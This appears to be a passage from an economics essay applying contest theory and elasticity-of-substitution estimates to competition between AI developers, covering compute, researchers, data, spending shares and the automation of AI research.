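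### Fixed proportions

At σ = 0 the CES function becomes the Leontief function, in which composite effort equals the smallest ratio of an input to the amount needed per unit of effort. The input with that ratio is the bottleneck. Rai and Sarin's axioms exclude this exact case, but it gives the term a precise meaning.

Suppose that a developer has enough chips for 4 units of composite effort, enough data for 3 and enough researchers for 1. It produces only 1 unit because researchers are the bottleneck input. If its rival also produces 1 unit and r = 1, each has an even chance of winning. Increasing the number of researchers by 1 percent would improve the developer's odds by r percent, while adding chips or data would not change them.

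If the developer doubles its research staff, its chance of winning rises to 67 percent, and if it triples its staff, the chance rises to 75 percent. Further hiring has no effect because data has become the bottleneck. Adding both data and staff would help until chips ran short at 4 units, when the chance of winning would be 80 percent. The value of relieving a bottleneck therefore depends on how much slack there is in the next scarcest input. A developer with chips for 4 units but data for only 1.1 would gain very little from tripling its staff.

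When the inputs are exactly in balance, increasing any single input by 1 percent leaves composite effort unchanged, but decreasing it by 1 percent reduces composite effort by 1 percent. The effective decisiveness of each input is therefore zero for an increase and r for a decrease. At this point, the question of which input "matters most" has no answer unless the direction of the change is specified.

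A developer that can buy every input at given prices never has a bottleneck in equilibrium, even with fixed proportions, because it would not pay for chips it could not use. It buys the inputs in balance, and its spending has a decisiveness of r. Low substitutability therefore creates a bottleneck only if supply is also limited or the developer ordered inputs before it knew what it would need.

The bottleneck picture can be roughly right even without the extreme assumption of exactly fixed proportions (σ = 0). In the example with a fourfold lead in compute, talent's effective decisiveness at σ = 0.25 is 0.98 out of a possible 1.

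### Adding the inputs instead

Hausken's additive model is a CES contest if all its exponents equal the same number m, and m is below 1. Each player's weighted sum of inputs is then the m-th power of a CES composite with σ = 1/(1 − m), so the decisiveness of the contest, r, also equals m.

The parameter m therefore determines both r and σ. At m = 0.5, the contest has r = 0.5 and σ = 2. At m = 0.9, it has r = 0.9 and σ = 10. The model with equal exponents cannot describe a decisive contest, say with r = 2, in which the inputs are imperfect substitutes. It also cannot describe complements, since σ is always above 1. Exponents of 1 or more do not help, because each player then uses only one input. This is a serious limitation for AI, where the main uncertainty is whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. The CES contest keeps r and σ separate.

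The comparison also helps explain Hausken's result that additional inputs reduce rent dissipation. When all exponents equal m and the players are equal, dissipation in Hausken's solution is m/2, the usual r/2, regardless of the number of inputs. Dissipation falls when the new inputs have lower exponents than the original one, as in the earlier example with exponents of 1 and 0.5.

With unequal exponents, however, the model no longer satisfies Rai and Sarin's scaling rule, and the share of the prize dissipated depends on the prize's size. In the same example, dissipation is 45 percent of a prize of 10 but 49.5 percent of a prize of 100. Each player spends 0.25 on the input with diminishing returns in both cases, so all the additional spending for the larger prize goes to the other input.

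Inputs that are substitutes in the formula may also rise and fall together in practice. In one of Hausken's examples, one player's first input becomes more productive while its rival's stays the same. At first, the player uses more of that input and less of the other. Once the input is more than 1.89 times as productive as it was originally, the player cuts both, because it is so far ahead that it needs less of each. If a laboratory reduced its spending on chips and researchers at the same time, that would therefore not show that the two are complements.

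### When the inputs belong to different people

In the models so far, a single owner chooses all of a developer's inputs. Economists have mostly studied complementarity in contests between groups, where each member chooses its own effort, bears the cost alone and shares the prize, so members are tempted to free-ride.

In *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010) model contests between groups, such as research teams. A group's impact is a CES function of its members' efforts, r is 1, and every member of the winning group enjoys the whole prize. They find that if the groups are the same size and each group's members value the prize equally, σ has no effect on anyone's effort. They explain that scaling up all of a group's efforts scales up its impact in proportion, and only the ratio of impacts affects the odds. σ drops out for the same reason when a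 developer can buy everything.

For example, suppose two groups of ten compete for a prize worth 100 to each member. Each member contributes 2.5, so each group spends 25. A single owner who collected the benefits of all ten members would value the prize at 1,000 and spend 250 against a similar rival. The groups underspend by a factor of ten at every σ, so members do not contribute more when their colleagues cannot replace them.

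When members value the prize differently, σ does affect their group's chance of winning. The published version, *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts* (Kolmar and Rommeswinkel, 2013), concludes that greater complementarity makes the members' efforts more alike but reduces such a group's chance of winning. By the formula in the 2010 paper, a pair who value the prize at 150 and 50, facing a pair who both value it at 100, win about 60 percent of the time when efforts are close to perfect substitutes, with the member who values it more making nearly all the effort. Their chance is 50 percent at σ = 2 and falls to 43 percent as σ approaches zero, because the other member's reluctance limits what the pair can achieve together.

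This result also holds for a single laboratory, but for a reason other than free-riding. A group member who values the prize at 150 puts in effort under the same conditions as a buyer who values it at 1 and pays 1/150 for each unit of that member's effort. The group therefore behaves like one buyer who faces a different price for each input, with a higher price for members who value the prize less. Like the mismatched pair, a developer with one cheap and one expensive input does better when it can rely on the cheap one.

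The 2010 paper's results about group size do not carry over to the CES composite for compute and talent. In that paper, when all members value the prize equally, the odds between two groups are the ratio of their sizes raised to the power 1/(σ − 1). A group of 11 facing a group of 10 has a 72 percent chance of winning at σ = 1.1 and a 28 percent chance at σ = 0.9. The jump occurs because Kolmar and Rommeswinkel do not make the weights add up to one. If everyone's effort stays the same, adding members raises the group's impact without limit as σ approaches 1 from above, and drives it to zero as σ approaches 1 from below. The composite's weights do add up to one, and both developers use the same list of inputs, so there is no such jump at σ = 1.

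Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, avoid the problem by considering only values of σ above 1. They point out that below 1, two people would together produce less than one person making the same individual effort. They also let the winners divide the prize, which further disadvantages a large group. If the members split the whole prize and the cost of effort is linear, the larger group is still more likely to win when σ is below 2. Their formula gives a group of 20 a one-third chance of beating a group of 10 when efforts are perfect substitutes, and a two-thirds chance at σ = 1.5. For members of the larger group to be better off individually as well, σ must be below 1.5.

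The larger group benefits because spreading a given total effort over more people increases its impact. A laboratory cannot gain in this way by spreading its chips over more sites. *Group size and group success in conflicts* also finds that features other than complementarity, namely returns to scale and what it calls social-interaction effects, determine whether larger groups have an advantage when their members value the prize equally.

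Fixed proportions also create a coordination problem within groups. Lee (2012), in *Weakest-link contests with group-specific public good prizes*, studies contests in which only the lowest effort in each group counts. These contests have many equilibria, because no member gains by working harder than the least active colleague. If members can also change their efforts together, only one equilibrium remains, in which the member who values the prize least determines the group's effort. Nobody free-rides, because any reduction in one member's effort lowers the group's chance of winning. In Lee's example with two members in each group, the one who values the prize more has a reason to subsidise the other.

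A laboratory with a single budget avoids this coordination problem because it can move money from chips to salaries when researchers are the bottleneck. The members in Lee's model need a subsidy to achieve the same result.

*Perfect-Substitutes, Best-Shot, and Weakest-Link Contests between Groups* (Sheremeta, 2011) reports an experiment in which each group had one strong player, who valued the prize more, and two weak ones. When only the lowest effort in a group counted, players hardly free-rode and made similar efforts, at the level that was best for the group. When only the highest effort counted, the strong players made most of the effort. When efforts were perfect substitutes, all players made significantly more effort than the theory predicted. The experiment therefore supports the theory better for complements than for substitutes, at least in how much people spend.

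A laboratory's management is closer to the planner in *Effort complementarity and role assignments in group contests* (Kobayashi, 2023), who assigns roles to maximise the group's chance of winning. If one person can take several roles, the most productive member should take all of them, however complementary the efforts are. If each person can take only one role, the best assignment depends on the degree of complementarity.

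Free-riding matters again when the inputs to AI development have separate owners. Suppose a cloud company provides the chips for a joint project, a laboratory provides the researchers, and each keeps only part of the profit. Each will contribute less than a single owner of both would. If the inputs are strong complements and the laboratory has the smaller stake, the cloud company may gain more by paying some of the researchers' salaries than by installing more chips. Models that treat a whole country as one player, as Root does with the United States and China, leave out the same problem. A country's companies may benefit from a national lead that each would prefer the others to pay for.

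## How far compute, researchers and data can replace one another in practice

In the earlier example of a fourfold compute lead, the leader's chance of winning was 70 percent at σ = 2.5 and 50 percent with fixed proportions (σ = 0). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the main attempt to estimate σ for leading AI laboratories and obtained one estimate near each of these values of σ. They used 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

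### Two estimates from the same data

The method assumes that laboratories minimise costs and can buy both inputs freely, so that σ can be read from how their compute per employee responds to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is about 2.6, which would make the two strong substitutes. Each firm has its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within firms over time.

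A second version of the estimate redefines the compute input, because researchers who want to know whether an idea works in a very large model may have to test it in a model of nearly that size. If so, a laboratory whose research compute grows only as fast as its largest models cannot run more useful experiments. The new input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its main training runs, times a constant x. The constant allows for extrapolation from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the size is informative enough, x is 1,000. In the regression, this change adds training compute as a control. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean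 that compute and researchers have to be used in fixed proportions.

The same data can suggest either that compute and labour are substitutes or that they are complements. Suppose that over several years the price of a unit of compute falls tenfold, the largest training run grows to use 100 times as much compute, wages double, and compute takes a growing share of the research budget. Per unit, compute has become much cheaper relative to labour and has gained budget share, which happens only when σ is above 1. But a near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much as before, or five times as much relative to wages. By that measure, compute has become more expensive and still gained budget share, which makes it a complement to labour.

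Which estimate applies depends on x. If researchers learn to extrapolate from ever smaller runs as fast as the frontier grows, the number of useful experiments grows in line with raw compute, and the first estimate applies. The second applies if x stays constant. Under the second definition, a developer with four times its rival's research compute does not count as ahead if its flagship model is also four times as large, because it can run no more near-frontier experiments than the rival.

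### How weak the data are

Whitfill and Wu have no direct data on research compute, so they estimate it from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and apply that ratio to every firm in every year. The constant term would absorb any error in the ratio if the true ratio were constant, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong, since it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

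If research compute is always a third of training compute, training compute appears on both sides of the second regression and cancels out. The regression then compares headcount with relative prices at a given level of training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means only that headcount hardly responded to relative prices when training compute was held fixed, which does not show that researchers are useless without more experiments.

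The first estimate has a different weakness. Laboratories expanded their training runs enormously during these years, partly because investors gave them more money and larger models worked better. Compute prices were falling at the same time, so the regression may attribute growth to falling prices when it had other causes.

The other variables are also measured roughly. The headcounts do not separate researchers from sales staff. Reliable wage data come from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and Whitfill and Wu fill the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Because the sample has only four firms, the standard errors are also uncertain.

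Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks leave the second estimate close to zero or below it, but they change the first one a lot. It is 2.3 for DeepMind alone, 1.5 (standard error 0.7) for the years from 2020, and 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs mild complements rather than substitutes.

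An older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), used a different method and found a value in between. For 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, it related each model's improvement over earlier work to the compute the model used and the quality of its research team, inferred from the team's publication records. The estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1. However, the study used an approximation that is most accurate near 1, and it counted only the compute used by the published models. Computer vision papers from the 2010s are also a poor guide to laboratories that spend billions of dollars on experiments.

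### What a share of performance means

A much larger dataset seems to favour compute, at least at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explain each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by its training compute, release period and developer. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. Compute's share of the fitted score was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period, and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, the best in the latest. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores.

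Differences in efficiency are also large. Algorithmic progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The most efficient developer needed about 61 times less compute than the benchmark group of small developers. Even within the main companies, after adjusting for release dates, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into performance 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th.

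The study does not show that researchers can do little to make up for missing chips, partly because it has no measure of researchers. Their work is included somewhere in the 7.5-fold shared gain, the differences between developers and the differences between models, and it may also affect whether a developer can carry out a very large training run at all.

The regression also assumes how readily efficiency can substitute for compute. It treats each source of efficiency as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, so doubling efficiency is worth exactly as much as doubling compute, at any scale. In effect, this fixes σ between compute and efficiency at 1. The regression can therefore use the data to estimate the size of the factors, but not σ.

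The share of performance attributed to an input depends on how much each input changed. Training compute at the frontier rose almost 5,000-fold while shared efficiency rose 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 81 percent of the combined increase, close to the published range. If compute had also risen only 7.5-fold, its share would have been 50 percent, even with the same technology. If every developer had the same number of chips, compute would explain none of the differences in performance between them, although losing its chips would still ruin any developer.

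The study measures how much compute better methods saved in reaching a fixed score. The compute that major developers needed to reach a low score of 15 percent fell about fifty-fold. Mertens and colleagues find no comparable saving at the frontier, where GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. Their compute figures for the largest proprietary models are estimates from outside the companies, and the study leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering. Compute remains the main source of frontier gains when they exclude the models with the most doubtful estimates.

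### Algorithms that work better at scale

A fixed efficiency factor may be the wrong way to describe algorithms. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training efficiency rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where that gain came from. They removed modern components from small language models, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested improved it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

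The bigger gains in algorithmic efficiency depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher level, which takes larger models. They extrapolate that the move to transformers, together with a 2022 correction in how developers divide compute between model size and data, accounts for 88 percent of the gains they can reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their reconstruction reaches a factor of 3,360 rather than 22,000, and it rests on models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than commercial language models.

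If an algorithm's percentage benefit rises with compute, the two are complements in the same sense as inputs with σ below 1. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. While A is below T, 1 percent more of either raises capability by 1 percent. Once A exceeds T, 1 percent more compute raises capability by about 2 percent, but better algorithms add nothing, so a developer with excellent researchers and few chips would have knowledge it could not use.

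This pattern may partly reflect where researchers chose to look. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories expecting ever more compute had good reason to search for methods that work at large scale, and little reason to search for ones that make the most of a small run. A laboratory with a lasting shortage of chips might direct its research differently, in which case σ would be higher after several years of shortage than historical data suggest.

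The scale results also suggest when each of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates applies. Researchers could have judged most of the small improvements from small runs, because the benefits hardly changed with scale. But small runs would have understated the value of the transformer, the most important improvement. Raw compute may therefore be a reasonable measure for routine refinements, while near-frontier experiments may be a better one for changes of architecture.

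### Compute and data

Evidence about data comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and training. The standard form, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, adds a term for model size to a term for data:

error = E + a/N^θ + b/D^θ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and E is error that no model can remove. The two terms normally have slightly different exponents, but setting both to θ shows the link to production theory. Subtracting E from the error and raising the rest to the power −1/θ gives a CES function of model size and data with ρ = −θ, so σ = 1/(1+θ). With θ = 0.3, σ is about 0.77. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, choose a value that corresponds to θ = 0.2 and σ of about 0.83. They treat compute and data as the inputs, which is a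 simplification because training compute is itself roughly six times N times D.

Besiroglu and colleagues interpret the formula's added terms as meaning that a developer with little data can compensate by training a larger model. This works, but each further increase in model size helps less, and no increase reduces the data term b/D^θ.

In the table, θ is 0.3 and the two terms start out equal. The table gives the removable error as a share of its starting value, first when data can grow in step with model size and then when data is fixed. The last column shows how much extra compute would have achieved the same result with plentiful data.

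| Increase in compute | Error, data grows | Error, data fixed | Worth as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 71% | 75% | 6.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 50% | 63% | 23-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 35% | 56% | 46-fold |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 102-fold |

A data shortage therefore takes away a larger share of the benefit of extra compute as compute grows. A developer with ten times as much compute as before loses about a third of the benefit, while one with a thousand times as much loses more than 95 percent. The example assumes that the developer trains on each token once, so repeated passes over the same text would soften the limit somewhat. Zhang and Zhang cite a 2024 forecast that developers would run out of high-quality language data by 2028.

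Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, lets developers turn compute into training data. Suppose that generating and checking a synthetic token takes as much compute as training on it, and that the token is as useful as a human-written one. Making data would then use at most half of the compute budget. A thousandfold increase in compute would be worth at least a 500-fold increase instead of a 46-fold one, and the data bottleneck would almost disappear.

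A model that merely rephrases its training text adds no information to it. But in mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers, so a developer can generate many attempts and keep the correct ones as training data. Compute is therefore probably a much better substitute for data in these subjects than in those where only a person can judge the answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, whereas developers may be able to keep expanding the data they use after initial training, with AI systems helping to design training exercises.

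Researchers disagree about how serious a data limit would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress makes data go further, which would keep data from becoming a bottleneck. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. If Millidge is right, developers have already been easing the data bottleneck by improving their data, and estimates of algorithmic progress have hidden the cost of doing so.

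### What laboratories spend on each input

Company accounts provide more evidence on compute and staff. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimates for OpenAI with stock market filings by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table combines its results with the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Input | Share of spending | Growth per year |
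|---|---|---|
| Staff | About a third of the cost of developing a model, in a 2024 estimate | 2- to 3-fold at leading laboratories, 2023–2025 |
| Experimental compute | 90% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 88% at Z.ai, 77% at MiniMax | About 3.3-fold, judging by the stock of all AI chips |
| Final training runs | 10% at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai, 23% at MiniMax | 4- to 5-fold since 2010 |

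Experimental compute here covers everything except the final training runs of released models, so it includes synthetic data generation and models that a company never released. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so their share of calculations is probably smaller. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data.

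The research group Epoch AI has broken down total costs at three companies. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year. Combining these figures with Denain and Wu's percentages gives a rough split of research spending. MiniMax spent 58 percent on experiments, 17 percent on final runs and 25 percent on staff, while Z.ai spent 63, 9 and 28 percent. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except serving users, so compute made up at least 59 percent of the total excluding serving costs.

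OpenAI operates on a larger scale, with total spending of $34 billion in 2025 (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Epoch AI puts its compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times the 2025 level, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. If the two sources count costs in the same way, compute, including the cost of serving users, was about half of OpenAI's 2025 spending.

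### When spending shares reveal exponents

If Z.ai can buy every input freely and adjust quickly, its spending shares equal its output elasticities, and the effective decisiveness of its staff is 0.28r.

The true figure is higher if Z.ai cannot hire everyone it wants at the going salary. But the reported staff costs include people who do no research, which makes the share too high. Cunningham and colleagues note that even when a company does not choose the cheapest mix of inputs, its budget shows what its managers believe each input is worth.

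Even a perfectly measured budget share shows only the effect of small changes in inputs. Suppose compute's share is 75 percent and the laboratory gets ten times as much compute with the same staff. Its composite effort rises 7.1-fold at σ = 2.5, 5.6-fold at σ = 1 and only 1.6-fold at σ = 0.25. Against an initially equal rival at r = 1, those increases give it an 88, 85 or 61 percent chance of winning, respectively. One year's accounts are consistent with all three values of σ. To estimate σ from budgets, an economist needs to see how shares change when relative prices change for reasons unrelated to the laboratory's plans. Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

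### An experiment that would settle σ

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI systems. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

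Comparing those three quantities distinguishes a low σ from a low weight on one input. If the proportional gain from doubling researchers, multiplied by the gain from doubling compute, equals the gain from doubling both, σ is 1. A smaller product means the inputs are complements, and a larger one means they are substitutes. The test still works with diminishing returns, as long as progress is a fixed power of composite effort. The table shows the predictions when the two inputs start with equal weight and doubling both doubles progress.

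| σ | Progress with twice the researchers | Product of the two separate doublings | Progress with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.47 | 2.15 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 1.47 | 1.3 |

Doubling an input would be too small a change for a real trial, because the difference between 1.41 and 1.33 would be hard to detect amid the ordinary variation between research teams. A manager's guess is also unlikely to be that precise. A tenfold change separates the cases clearly. AI agents have made such increases in research labour affordable, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers already run more experiments with their help. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such measures, but this is weak evidence of a bottleneck because the company did not hold compute fixed.

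The trial would have to last long enough for teams to change how they work, since a team that suddenly loses half its chips will at first keep following the plans it made when it had more chips. It would also have to vary the size of the model on which an improvement must work. Some teams could aim at a small model and others at one ten times larger, with the same staff and a range of compute budgets. If the teams aiming at the larger model need about ten times the compute to make equal progress, the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments. If they need only slightly more, raw compute is the better measure.

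## When AI systems do the research work

The formulas so far treat talent as people, but AI systems now do a growing part of the research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development work that AI systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. These systems run on chips, so automation changes how much a developer gains from one more chip or one more researcher.

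### Compute as experiments and as workers

Whitfill and Wu write the composite effort of a developer with AI researchers as

F(E, H + A × K/c)

Here E is experimental compute, H is human research labour, K is the compute that runs AI researchers, c is the compute each AI researcher needs at the start, and A is algorithm quality, which starts at 1. F is a CES function. Compute therefore enters twice, through experiments and through AI researchers. Algorithms also gain a new role, because better ones let the same chips run more AI researchers.

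Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of experimental compute and one of human labour, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. It then adds AI researchers that do nine times as much work as its human staff. The last three columns show the percentage rise in composite effort from a 1 percent increase in each input. Multiplying these percentages by r gives the effective decisiveness.

| | Composite effort | Experiments | AI researchers | Human researchers |
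|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| After, σ = 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| After, σ = 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.06 | below 0.01 |

In every case, human researchers lose more than four fifths of their weight to compute. The value of σ determines which use of compute gains that weight. If experiments and labour are substitutes, most of it goes to AI researchers, and if they are complements, nearly all of it goes to experiments.

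A developer with a fixed stock of chips must divide them between the two uses. In the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), the best plan is to run no AI researchers until the whole stock could do 1.5 times the work of the human staff. When it could do three times the staff's work, a fifth of the chips should run AI researchers, and this share approaches 40 percent as the stock grows further. A share that starts at zero can grow very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models that write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no data on how large this share is at any laboratory.

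### Tasks that only people can do

In Whitfill and Wu's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many complementary tasks, of which AI can do a share u. With X for AI labour, measured in human equivalents, research effort is

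R = (u^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − u)^(1/σ) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

In this formula, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. As u rises, the formula gives less weight to people and more to compute. It holds when AI labour is plentiful for the tasks it can do. When AI labour is scarce, people help with those tasks too, and research effort is H + X. The table gives research effort as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

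| Tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to staff | 10 times staff | 100 times staff | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 11 | 68 | 366 |

If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research effort less than sixfold, because the people doing the other half become the bottleneck. With AI labour at 100 times the human staff, 1 percent more human labour raises effort by 0.95 percent, so human talent matters almost as much as it did before automation. When AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, that figure falls to 0.34 percent. But widening the range of tasks AI can do adds little without more AI labour, as the first column shows, because the same chips are spread over more work.

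Tadepalli does not model a contest, but the formula can be used to calculate each developer's composite effort in one. Suppose two developers have equal staffs and r = 1, but the first has AI labour worth 100 times its staff and the second has AI labour worth 10 times its staff. The first wins 51 percent of the time if AI can do 20 percent of the tasks, 56 percent if it can do 50 percent, and 86 percent if it can do 90 percent. A lead in chips for running AI researchers is therefore worth little until AI can do most of the work.

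### When progress feeds on itself

AI systems that do research also help build their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would speed up AI progress without more chips or people. They multiply three quantities: how strongly algorithms respond to research effort, how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, and how strongly research effort responds to capability. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

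They estimate that a 1 percent increase in research inputs improves algorithmic efficiency by about 1 percent, because both have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that 1 percent better algorithms add 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point makes research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

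Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9 percent per index point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit was close to zero. A 9 percent gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, which would put the true average below 9 percent. But the gain per point has been rising, which an average doesn't show, and the survey appeared in April 2026, before most of the increase in autonomous work at Anthropic. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the loop was too weak in early 2026 than that it is too weak now.

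Tadepalli derives two conditions for a lasting acceleration. Each doubling of cumulative research must at least double both the work that AI researchers get out of a chip and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. Tadepalli estimates the effect on the ceiling using measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of task that AI can complete. Each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work.

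In the central estimate, a doubling of research makes AI researchers 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling 11-fold. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80 percent of them. Humans are a bottleneck in this model, but AI seems to be taking over tasks fast enough that the cost of running AI researchers is more likely to hold progress back. That conclusion depends on poor data, since estimates of efficiency growth range from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year.

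### Judgement that saves experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute. Better AI researchers reduce the need for it if they also choose better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this on eight AI research tasks. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. *TasteVal* compares the model's results with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts working under the same conditions.

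The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Good judgement multiplies E in the composite, so it is most valuable when experiments are the bottleneck. With σ = 0.5 and the AI researchers of the earlier example, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient raises composite effort from 1.6 to 3.3. Employing 2.3 times as many AI researchers would leave it at about 1.6.

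Compute used for reasoning may also replace some of the compute used for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53 percent more, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no gain in efficiency.

The models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency, with no sign of acceleration. The models have improved more at reaching good results quickly than at reaching better results. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either. The tasks also come with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

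TasteVal does not test how well models choose which problem to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the estimated agreement among humans was 77 percent.

Jaffe and Sherburn also use their result in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Each index point makes experimental compute about 15 percent more productive, which is almost enough for the loop to sustain itself, but this gain counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI. If AI did all the research, the loop would sustain itself under most of the assumptions they consider. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took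 more than about 30 percent. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai spent around 60 percent on experiments and at least a quarter on staff. By the same formula, the loop would not sustain itself at a laboratory with either budget, even if AI directed every experiment.

### The case that experiments stay the limit

Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Whether that would transform research depends on σ. With the weights used above and experimental compute held fixed, a thousandfold increase in research labour multiplies composite effort by 16 in the Cobb-Douglas case (σ = 1), but by only 1.67 at σ = 0.5.

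Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, algorithmic progress can become explosive only if improvements get easier to find quickly enough as algorithms advance. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this scenario fairly implausible.

Better algorithms do not remove the compute limit if researchers have to test ideas in near-frontier models. An improvement increases the effective compute for experiments and for the main training run by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Most of the past efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed depended on scale, so a large AI workforce without additional chips might achieve less than past progress implies.

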